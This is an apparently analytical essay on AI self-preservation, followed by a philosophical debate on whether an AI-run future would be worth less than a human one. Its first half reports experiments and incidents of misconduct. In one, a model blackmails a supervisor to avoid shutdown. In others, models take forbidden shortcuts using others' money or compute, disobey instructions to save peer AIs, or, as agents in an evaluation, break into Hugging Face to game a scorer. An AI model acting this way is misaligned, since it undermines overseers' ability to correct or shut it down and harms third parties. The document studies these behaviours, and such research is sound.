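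In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This looks more self-interested than finishing some maths problems, but the model may have been following a familiar plot, in which a threatened employee discovers a compromising secret. Researchers could test for self-interest by telling the model that its replacement will pursue exactly the same goal. Only an agent that cares about its own survival would then have as much reason to resist as before.

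The wording of some tests encourages a sinister answer. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) has a model choose between two strategies and give both the "superficial thoughts" that users will see and the "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A model that invents a secret motive may only be following the instructions.

### Breaking rules in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid such cues in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten recent models seven jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do. Every job had an approved method and a shortcut. Some shortcuts kept a machine or a training run going past its planned end, while others used money or computing power that belonged to someone else. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

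The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The differences between conditions say more about the cause:

| Change in conditions | Shortcut rate before | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|
| The rule against the shortcut becomes vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
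| The approved method stops working | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| The user says that success is critical | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Existential language is added to the critical stakes | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful for the task | 8.1% | 0.5% |

Models took the forbidden shortcut more often when the rules were vague, so confusion plays some part. But blocking the approved method had a much larger effect, even though the rule against the shortcut was just as clear. And when the shortcut was allowed, leaving no rule to misunderstand, the models rarely used it unless it helped. These results favour the explanation that models break rules to finish tasks. Dramatic language had almost no effect, which counts against both a strong survival drive and the imitation of stories, at least in these jobs.

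The records of the runs also suggest that the models took shortcuts to finish their tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed a task-related shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 89% of those, the model had tried the approved method first, and in 94% its ordinary text connected the shortcut with the task. In one job that was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the job unfinished. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake might have taken more than it needed.

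Clearer instructions helped here too, but didn't eliminate the shortcuts. In a small follow-up with a blocked method, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well.

*Understanding when and why agents scheme* (Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, March 2026) also reported low rates of scheming in realistic settings where agents could protect themselves, gain resources or guard their goals. Elstner summarises the baseline as near zero, apart from 3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Text the researchers wrote to encourage agency could produce high rates, but text from real products rarely did. It is therefore fairly easy to make an agent act like a schemer, and the rate in one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

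### Does reinforcement learning increase it?

If instrumental goals come from pursuing an objective, reinforcement learning might strengthen them, because it rewards a model for success. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 76 written scenarios to examine this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used that benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training.

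The model's developers released copies from many points in its training. It was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on automatically marked maths and coding problems. GPT-4o classified each copy's replies by whether they expressed instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. It flagged 25.0% of replies after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end of training.

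This pattern doesn't fit a simple link between more reinforcement and more instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths or code gives it little direct incentive to survive, acquire resources or deceive anyone.

The peak is uncertain because GPT-4o and a second judge agreed on only 55% of the replies at that point, compared with 88% at the end of training. The researchers also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, so if later copies reasoned longer, some may have reached the limit before producing a plan. The benchmark measures what a model writes, sometimes after a strong hint. One scenario includes a request for "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

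Older evidence on a different kind of training suggests the opposite trend. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that a 2023 questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues found that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. But such training may have changed how the assistant character talks about itself without changing what an agent does. Neither study tests reinforcement on tasks that last for days, where staying switched on would affect the reward much more.

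### Protecting another model

The goal of finishing a task doesn't explain every case in which a model resists shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), tested whether models would protect a different AI from shutdown. In one version, a model assessed another model's work, and a poor result would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model or themselves.

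Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned preservation. The models learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they read during the job. Saving the other model worked against the assigned task, so the goal of completing that task is a poor explanation for it. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain it either, because the model under test was not the one in danger.

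Imitation seems more plausible. In another article, Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect loved ones, or even strangers people empathise with. The researchers also mention a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". One could test these explanations by replacing the endangered AI with a human colleague who is about to lose their job. If models protect the human just as often, loyalty to other AIs is the wrong explanation.

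There is direct evidence that a model can learn self-preservation by imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on example answers in which an AI treats its own continued operation as worth preserving. In a comparison version, the answers still recommended keeping the system running, but only because stopping it would disrupt the work. Another AI then talked to the trained models in 36 new scenarios. The model trained to value its own continued operation argued hardest for its preservation. In one scenario, while working at a university help desk, it repeatedly recommended itself to a user who had asked only for a short note.

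This shows that such text can have the effect, but not how much it contributes to the behaviour of commercial models. To find out, developers would have to train two models on the same data, except with stories in which AIs fight for survival removed for one of them, and give both the same shutdown tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All of this evidence comes from artificial situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated how well each measured what it claimed to, how much of the topic it covered, and whether its results would hold in the real world. None scored highly on the last point. The review judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that self-preservation is unlikely. The models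 in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, published an investigation in August, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

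If METR is right, the agents mainly sought a high score, and neither survival nor resources seems to have mattered much to them for its own sake. This resembles the office experiments, where models broke rules mostly when doing so helped them succeed. But an agent that pursues a score may not do the task the test's designers intended. The attack also undermines the idea that task-driven agents are safe, since it harmed Hugging Face even though the agents don't seem to have been trying to preserve themselves.

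METR's judgement about the agents' motive is less certain than its count of the agents. The investigators relied on the agents' messages and reasoning, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drives its behaviour. The incident also didn't test whether the agents sought survival, so agents that cared about their scores could also have cared about staying switched on.

### How this differs from an animal's will to live

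Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that AI agents act to preserve themselves because they pursue goals with tools and awareness of their situation, not because they have a survival instinct. Most of the evidence on shutdown and shortcuts fits this explanation, but models' protection of other models fits it less well. Whether or not the explanation is right, AI agents differ greatly from animals in this respect.

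People and animals protect themselves even when they have no task to finish. A person pulls her hand away from a hot pan before she has had time to think, and looks both ways before crossing a street even after her errands are done. A rabbit runs from a fox although it has no task for death to interrupt. By contrast, the three models in Google DeepMind's experiment accepted shutdown in all 2,000 runs where they had already finished their work.

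Pain and fear, two of the inner mechanisms Heylighen describes, help explain why self-preservation in animals is so persistent, and they are hard to switch off by instruction. Knowing about danger is a poor substitute for feeling pain, since people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly, even after others have taught them what to avoid. Nobody has shown that an LLM has anything that plays this role, and a sentence in the prompt often changed whether it resisted.

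It is also less clear what an AI would be preserving. When GPT-4o's energy ran out in the simulated world, a character disappeared but GPT-4o was unharmed. Palisade's warning concerned the machine the model was running on, and in Google DeepMind's strongest version, the threat was to wipe the model. Ana would lose the equivalents of all three if she lost her body, but an AI might protect the character, the machine or the model and be indifferent to the other two.

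An AI could still come to seek survival as an animal does, without feeling anything. Evidence for this would be a model that resisted shutdown at similar rates across unrelated tasks, when it had no task, and when a successor would continue its work, with clear instructions doing little to reduce the resistance. The equivalent for resources would be an agent that kept collecting credits after its budget was covered, as people save money for needs they can't yet foresee.

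## Would a future shaped by AI goals be worth less?

If an AI came to seek survival as persistently as an animal does, it would share an important goal with people. Some people conclude from this that it doesn't matter whether humans or AIs shape the future. To test that conclusion fairly, we have to count a good life the same whether a human or a machine lives it. Whether people may still favour their own kind is a separate question.

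### From shared means to shared ends

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Humans want to survive and acquire resources.
2. Any sufficiently capable AI will want to survive and acquire resources.
3. So humans and AIs have fundamentally the same goals.
4. So the world loses nothing of value if AIs replace humans.

Step 2 goes beyond the evidence from today's models, which mostly broke rules to finish their tasks. But even if step 2 is true, step 3 doesn't follow. Two people might ask a bank for the same loan, one to open a hospice and the other to open a casino. Both want the money and protect their credit rating, but the town would get a different building depending on who received the loan. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with very different final goals, so it can't show that humans and AIs have the same ones.

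Even if people also value survival for its own sake, each person mainly wants their own survival and that of the people they love, and few would be content with survival alone. For example, a century in a dreamless coma would satisfy the desire to stay alive but almost no other desire.

A related argument appeals to competition. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a New York Times report in which Google co-founder Larry Page tells Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence will one day compete for resources and the best will win. The same web page quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans had succeeded earlier species. But the winner of a competition for resources is only sure to be the best at getting resources, as in Bostrom's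 story about uploads, where the minds that win are the ones that gave up music.

A better version of the argument holds that the shared means are themselves worth having. Almost any ambitious agent needs accurate beliefs and has to try new things, so a civilisation of AIs might be full of science and invention even if its final goal was dull. Yudkowsky replies in *Value is Fragile* that most agents would explore only as much as their goals required. For example, if an agent has a million days and 100 possible activities, and needs one day to find out how well each serves its goal, it can finish exploring in 100 days and repeat the best activity for the other 999,900. It then spends only 0.01% of its time on anything new. Real engineering problems would take much longer to exhaust, so an AI civilisation might be inventive for as long as there was something useful left to learn, whereas people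 want variety even when it isn't useful.

So the argument from shared means fails. But the AIs' ends might still be as good as human ones, so its failure doesn't show that an AI future would be worth less.

### Barnett's case for indifference

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, made a stronger case that doesn't require AIs to want what humans want. He starts from total utilitarianism, which ranks possible worlds by the total welfare of everyone in them. On the hedonistic version, welfare consists of good and bad experiences, and on the preference version it consists of getting what one wants. Both versions count welfare equally, whoever has it. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, and both the person and the AI may get satisfaction from the result.

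Aligned AIs could still produce more welfare than unaligned ones if they were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett finds both reasons weak.

Barnett points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it may not be very rare. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a machine could imitate. The octopus is limited evidence about software, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems and bodies to protect. Barnett's simpler argument is that developers would probably build aligned and unaligned AIs in similar ways and train them on similar text. Alignment is supposed to change a system's goals, and it isn't obvious why that would affect whether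 the system is conscious.

Barnett argues that humans set a low standard for AIs to match in creating conscious beings. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, as with farm animals. Most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres, even if the data centres could run huge numbers of happy minds. Barnett also cites a breakdown of a typical American household's spending in 2019, in which only 3.1% went on gifts and charity. He expects that people with aligned AIs would mostly use them to become richer, and that AI workers would be conscious or not depending on which kind was cheaper. The same economic pressures would apply if AIs were in charge.

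AIs could even have more total welfare than humans if there were more of them. Suppose there are 1,000 billion units of income to share, and a person or AI with income *c* has a welfare of ln *c*. If ten billion humans get 100 units each, total welfare is 10 billion × 4.6, or 46 billion. If 100 billion AIs get 10 units each, it is 100 billion × 2.3, or 230 billion. Each AI is poorer than each human, but the AIs' total welfare is five times as high. This assumes that AIs experience the benefits of income as humans do.

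Barnett concludes that work on alignment may be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian point of view. He contrasts this with two other moral perspectives.

| Moral perspective | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, including the far future | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, and perhaps neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive | Clearly positive if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
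| Helping people who are alive now or soon will be | Clearly positive | Probably negative if the risk of extinction is below about one in three |

The first row conflicts with a common argument for putting the prevention of human extinction above almost everything else. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life, the universe might lose every good thing that Earth's descendants could have created. But an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build something. Barnett doesn't think human extinction caused by AI would leave the universe empty, but he still thinks it would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die.

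He is least sympathetic to the second perspective. It implies that delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would be justified if that reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die because of the delay.

The one-in-three figure in the last row comes from work by the economist Chad Jones and depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. In an example with invented figures, life at today's income is worth 6, death is worth 0, and AI would make everyone 20 times richer. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the gain is ln 20, or about 3, and life becomes worth 9. The gamble is then worth taking as long as the risk of death is below one in three. But many economists think extra income loses its value faster. On one standard formula the gain is only 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 14%, and infinite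 wealth would barely raise it. Longer lives would make more difference. If AI doubled the value of people's lives by doubling their length, a selfish person could accept a risk of up to one half. Jones's models show the same pattern.

This calculation covers only people who are already alive. Barnett's total utilitarian conclusion depends on what the universe would be like after them.

### Deserving kindness and deserving power

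Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs people should be happy to see inherit the universe. He distinguishes between an AI being a moral patient, so that mistreating it would be wrong, and an AI having preferences whose fulfilment would make the world better. A violent dictator is a moral patient, so it would be wrong to torture him, but it would also be wrong to give him a country, because fulfilling his preferences would not make the world better.

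Christiano thinks the second property matters far more for the long-run future. If one conscious AI turned a galaxy into paperclips, the result would be only one satisfied mind. Barnett would answer that the work might take a whole civilisation of conscious AIs. Even if so, the amount of welfare would depend on what kind of workers are best at making paperclips, and nobody would be trying to give them good lives.

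People who are relaxed about AI successors often think of them as children who will grow up differently from their parents. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing something like profit, though he accepts that neither comparison is close. He also worries that companies will be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming lovable. People who doubted that such an AI should run the world might then look heartless, even if they were right.

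But Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. Christiano guessed, very tentatively, that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the value that failed alignment would otherwise lose.

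In one of Christiano's examples, people simulate a planet, wait until evolution produces an intelligent species there, and give that species control of the real world. If the species had a history much like ours, it would be hard to explain why our values should shape the universe rather than theirs. If every civilisation did the same, they would in effect be trading worlds with one another. To avoid rewarding selfish civilisations, each could first test whether the species it had simulated would be equally generous. Christiano calls the plan insane and doesn't propose it as a way to build AI, but it makes it harder to believe that only humans could be trusted with the future. An LLM differs from the simulated species because it has learned a great deal from humans but has no evolutionary history of living among others of its kind.

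Christiano would rather build an aligned AI even if an unaligned one would probably be a good successor, because people could then take their time and hand over control later. Barnett replies that this option is valuable only to someone who expects humanity to use it well. He is right that its value depends on what people would do. If a handover would double the value of the future, and there is a 10% chance that people would recognise this and go through with it, having the option adds 10% to the value of the human future. But an irreversible handover to an AI that turned out badly would leave no comparable chance to correct the mistake.

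### How much can change before value disappears?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a mind could share nearly all human values and still produce a worthless future. A mind without boredom, for example, might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends without doing either. A third, which did not value conscious experience, might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

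Whether these futures are worthless depends partly on how the ingredients of value combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of variety, contact with reality and conscious experience. If its worth is the product of the three scores, a single zero makes it worthless. If its worth is their average, a future with one zero and two perfect scores is still worth two-thirds of the maximum.

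Treating value as a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, seems right for consciousness, at least to people who think that nothing matters unless someone experiences it. It is less clearly right for boredom. A being that enjoyed the same wonderful afternoon forever without tiring of it would have a happy life by hedonistic standards, because the thousandth repetition would feel as good as the first. So Yudkowsky and a hedonistic utilitarian could agree about what an AI would do and still disagree about how much the result was worth.

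Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these qualities. This suggests that an AI with them might create something worthwhile without inheriting human morality in detail, even if it had little else in common with people.

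The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more general argument in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He notes a criticism by Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that Yudkowsky's examples remove some very particular values, so they don't show that every small difference would be a disaster. The best general argument he has found is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being useful once people aim at it. Two sets of values can favor the same choices in ordinary situations because they developed in those situations, but a very powerful agent can reach extreme situations, where they may favor different ones.

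Suppose the real worth of having an amount *x* of something is 10*x* − *x*², but an AI has learned simply that more is better. As *x* goes from 0 to 5, real worth rises from 0 to 25, and the AI's behaviour looks perfect. If the AI later becomes able to raise *x* to 20, real worth falls to 200 − 400 = −200. It falls only because I chose a formula that turns downward. If real worth were instead the logarithm of *x*, more would always be better and the AI's mistake would be harmless. As Carlsmith says, the general argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the two sets of values diverge.

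Barnett doubts that the differences would be so extreme, since AIs learn human concepts from human text and these will probably influence what they want. Soares thinks this is false comfort, and uses a parable to explain why. An AI that began by predicting text becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human and never say the same thing twice, because the AI picked up complicated preferences in training. But nobody is watching, and the AI feels nothing. Soares considers this future as empty as a universe of paperclips, even though the AI's values came from human text and weren't simple.

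In another of Soares's stories, humans meet alien drones that would gladly kill them for their resources. When the humans ask whether the drones are sentient, the drones answer that their queen is, but they don't see why her sentience should make her care about anyone else. Barnett's argument can partly accommodate this story, since the queen's satisfaction counts in his total. But the story is a good reply to people who expect any conscious AI to respect other conscious beings.

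Both stories describe possibilities and give no reason to think them likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like them, because they think developers can't yet control what a superintelligent AI would care about. On their book's website, they also reject a future frozen in the values of the 21st century. They worry that an AI with no interest in variety would take everything and leave no room for other civilisations.

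### Good things made on purpose

Critics of Barnett also say he focuses too much on the welfare that people and AIs would get from pursuing their own ends. They argue that agents who deliberately try to create good lives might produce far more welfare per unit of computing power. The difference in value between human and AI futures would then depend mainly on how many resources each devoted to doing good.

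Suppose humans would spend 10% of their resources on deliberate good and AIs 1%. Let resources used for other purposes produce 1 unit of value as a side effect, and let resources used for deliberate good produce *k* units. If *p* is the share used deliberately, the value of a future is

*V* = *pk* + (1 − *p*)

How much the gap in generosity matters depends on *k*. If *k* is 1,000, the human future is worth 100 + 0.9 = 100.9 and the AI future 10 + 0.99 = 10.99, so the human future is worth about nine times as much. If *k* is only 2, the values are 1.1 and 1.01, and the human future is worth about 9% more.

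Barnett would argue for a low *k* because an AI that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes someone else equally happy. The critics answer that selfish agents have little reason to create more happy beings. Ten billion selfish people could enjoy only a tiny part of the happiness that whole galaxies could support, whereas someone who wanted to maximise happiness would fill those galaxies with happy minds. The critics also suspect that current training gives AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences, so a selfish AI might not be trying to make itself happy.

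The values of *p* are no easier to estimate. The 3.1% that households give away is below the 10% in the example, and most charity isn't an attempt to create new happy beings. But people might become more generous as they became richer and had longer to reflect. Those who cared about creating such beings could also buy a disproportionate share of resources, since computing power in distant galaxies might be cheap if most people competed for land on Earth and famous stars instead. Nobody knows what *p* would be for AIs, but if they devoted 20% of their resources to the same kind of good, their future would be worth 200.8, about twice as much as the human one.

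Good intentions might not be enough either, because two agents could both want to create wonderful experiences but disagree about which experiences are wonderful. If AIs devoted the same 10% as humans, but their idea of a good life was worth only a hundredth as much, their *k* would be 10 instead of 1,000. Their future would be worth 1.9, compared with 100.9 for the human one.

Another critic asks what someone who already has a particular set of values should expect. In the critic's example, there are a million possible value systems, and human society contains 1,000 of them, including yours, all with equal influence. An AI aligned with humanity would give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI that drew its values at random from the million would on average give them a weight of one in a million. Your values would therefore get a thousand times more weight on average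 from the aligned AI, even though most humans don't share them.

The numbers are only for illustration, and real AIs wouldn't draw their values at random. Barnett also thinks that conscious AIs might well arrive at utilitarianism because creating many good experiences is a simple idea, much as different civilisations arrived at pyramids. The critic suspects that humans became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. AIs that lack some of these may understand the idea without caring about it. Barnett replies that AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain too, and that strong empathy doesn't seem necessary for utilitarian views.

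The critics have the stronger argument on the main issue. We know that some humans try to do good impartially, and we know much less about what a powerful unaligned AI would try to do. This gives someone who is unsure how either future would go a reason to prefer the human one, but the reason isn't decisive, because AIs might turn out to be more generous than people.

### If AIs are not conscious

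Under hedonistic utilitarianism, an unconscious AI has no welfare, however many goals it achieves. In the example, the 99% of resources that AIs use for their own purposes would then produce nothing of value. An unconscious AI could still deliberately create conscious beings, so the other 1% might keep its value.

| Case | Human future | AI future | Human future divided by AI future |
|---|---|---|---|
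| AIs are conscious, *k* = 1,000 | 100.9 | 10.99 | about 9 |
| AIs are conscious, *k* = 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 | about 1.09 |
| AIs are not conscious, *k* = 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 | about 10 |
| AIs are not conscious, *k* = 2 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 55 |

Whether AIs are conscious matters enormously unless nearly all value comes from deliberate effort. Barnett's case for indifference does not place nearly all value there, so it depends heavily on the AIs being conscious.

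The last two rows favor the human future, however, because they assume that everything in it still produces welfare as a side effect. If people handed nearly all the work to unconscious machines, most of that welfare would disappear too. If neither future had valuable side effects, the human one would be worth ten times as much for any value of *k*, because humans devote ten times as much to doing good. And if unconscious AIs had no interest in creating conscious beings, the AI future would be worth nothing.

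Someone unsure whether AIs are conscious can still estimate their expected welfare. If there is a 70% chance that they are conscious, and conscious AIs would get the same welfare as humans from the same resources, their expected welfare is 70% of the human amount. Barnett points out that machines might also be more efficient. If conscious AIs got twice as much welfare from each unit of energy, their expected welfare would be 140% of the human amount.

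Preference utilitarianism gives a different answer. If satisfying a preference is good whether or not anyone feels satisfied, unconscious AIs could have lives that matter. But preference utilitarians then have to say which preferences count, because it would be strange if an AI booking agent's aim of getting a cheap seat made the world better in the same way as Ana's hope of seeing her sister.

Consciousness could also make an AI future worse than an empty one. Pain evolved because it helps to control behaviour, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if that made them more useful. This could happen even under human control. People who buy meat from factory farms already tolerate a great deal of suffering in other species, and an AI aligned only with human interests might tolerate it in digital minds.

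### Would other humans' values ruin the future too?

Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values can make a future worthless, as those who rely on the fragility of value believe, it isn't clear why other humans are any safer than AIs. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one of wonderful experiences inside a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standards those friends would ruin the future.

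People who agree about almost everything can still want opposite things if given unlimited power. Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, while some negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In ordinary life both would give to the same charities. With that power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while these negative utilitarians might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith adds that two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each regard the other's universe as a waste.

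The argument also applies to a person's own future self, because their values can change after a book, a love affair or even indigestion. Someone who took fragility to its limit would trust only their present self with the future. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and thinks there are many ways to avoid it. But it is a useful test, because any reason to trust other humans may also be a reason to trust some AIs.

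One answer is that humans have similar bodies and brains and grow up in families and societies, so most people would probably recognise much of what others want as worthwhile. LLMs share some human culture but no human biology, and their answers in surveys and games only partly resemble human ones. But Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown how much similarity is enough. If common ground does protect humans from one another, the fragility argument must be weaker than it first appeared.

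Similar starting points also don't guarantee good values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some humans are sociopaths or sadists.

People might instead come to agree through reflection. A bridge built on false beliefs may fall down, but the world doesn't correct a mistaken final goal in the same way. Yudkowsky uses this contrast to explain why an AI could become more competent while its values went astray. Carlsmith asks why human reflection would be any different. Humans also start with messy, conflicting desires, and small differences in how they resolve those conflicts could leave them with very different values.

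Population ethics shows how widely careful thinkers can disagree. One world might have one billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another might have one trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Under total utilitarianism, these worlds are worth 100 billion and 1,000 billion, so the larger one is ten times better. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the threshold is 2, the smaller world is worth 98 billion and the larger one is worth minus 1,000 billion. Philosophers have discussed such cases for decades without agreeing.

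The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, concludes that humans left to themselves would probably miss nearly all the value they could create. He guesses that a world built on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would be worth less than 10% of an optimal world, built on the correct theory if there is one. He also guesses that an unguided world like today's would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. On those figures, ordinary human control would achieve less than 1% of the possible value.

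He therefore wants people to hand over most important decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their minds for good reasons, but only after strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and after they have proved themselves on smaller decisions. His argument applies to AIs that people have deliberately made trustworthy, so it doesn't support indifference to which AIs emerge. The percentages are also guesses, and they depend on the best futures being vastly better than merely good ones.

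Compromise is a more promising reply to Carlsmith than agreement is. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to how many people would accept each theory after reflection. If 50% would become total utilitarians, 30% would care only about people who exist anyway and 20% would accept a critical-level theory, an AI could look for plans that all three groups liked. For example, very happy new lives would satisfy the first and third groups, and the second might not mind as long as existing people kept what they needed. He also suggests that current human values could govern the region around Earth, while people or AIs used distant galaxies to create as much value as possible. A bargain like this works best when the parties want different things, because two groups that both wanted every galaxy would each have to give up a great deal.

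Carlsmith thinks the problem is partly about power. People have always had different values, but laws, rivals and elections limit what each person can do, so they have mostly lived together without finding out what any one of them would do with absolute power. A commenter on his essay draws a similar comparison with population growth. Every new person has somewhat different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, but few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. An argument against AI must be flawed if it would also condemn ordinary births. The commenter accepts that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed an alliance against humans.

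A balance of power isn't enough by itself, though. Carlsmith imagines a world divided among AIs that want staples, AIs that want thumbtacks and so on. No single AI rules it, but people may still lose everything if all the powerful AIs are indifferent to human welfare and people have nothing to offer them in trade. He concludes that those who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, but don't need to control everything.

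## May humans prefer human values because they are their own?

Barnett and most of his critics value a good life equally, whoever lives it. Most people, however, care more about their own children than about other people's, and many would choose a human future over an equally good one run by machines. Philosophers disagree about whether that preference is a reasonable loyalty or a prejudice.

*Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a press report of an argument at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Google's Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

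Speciesism, a word the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in the 1970s, means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page's accusation commits him to counting the equal interests of humans and digital beings equally, but not to letting the machines take over. If a person and a conscious AI have an equal interest in staying alive, killing the person for the AI's sake is as bad as the reverse. To justify replacing humans, Page would need a further claim, such as that the AIs would have better lives or that there would be more of them.

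Musk's answer fits several positions. He may think that humans matter more simply because they are human. He may think only that humans are allowed to side with humans, just as Ana may pay for her sister's wedding dress without paying for a stranger's. Or he may prefer humans because he knows they are conscious and isn't sure about machines. This last position isn't speciesism, since it applies to any being whose consciousness is in doubt. The second is the most useful here because it doesn't require believing that humans are better. But it wouldn't permit humans to torment conscious machines, just as Ana may not steal the stranger's savings to buy the dress.

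### The descendants argument

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from their work for a time. Then the robots, like grown children, would seek their own fortunes while humanity, the ageing parent, faded away. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) credits Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with suggesting early on that such a replacement could be desirable.

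The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs would be descendants of our civilisation, because it would build them, train them on its records and give them roles in its economy. Human descendants, he says, would probably also develop strange values, come to dominate the world and push us aside, as people fear AIs will, only more slowly. A villager from the year 1400 might be appalled by a modern nurse who lives alone, votes and has no religion, yet few people today wish the villager could have prevented her way of life. If we don't demand that distant human descendants keep our values, Hanson sees little reason to demand it of AIs.

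The usual reply is that future humans will share much more with us than an unaligned AI would. They will probably still have bodies that feel pain, a long childhood and a need for other people, and they will learn their values from parents who learned theirs the same way.

An example with invented numbers can illustrate what this reply depends on. Suppose half of what people value comes from biology and stays fixed, while each generation keeps 98% of the other half, which comes from culture. After 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of the cultural half would remain, so the total overlap with today's values would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 72%. An AI that learned all of the cultural half and none of the biological half would start at 50%. If each new version also kept 98% of the previous version's values, and a new version came out every month, the overlap would fall to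 about 22% in 40 months.

Hanson could answer that genetic engineering or uploading might change the fixed half too. If all human values drifted at 2% per generation, the overlap after 1,000 years would be only 45%. But a person can dislike both kinds of drift and still prefer the slower one because it leaves time to object. Expecting human values to change is also a poor reason not to care how they change. Ana expects to have different opinions at 70, but she would still refuse a pill that replaced her opinions at random.

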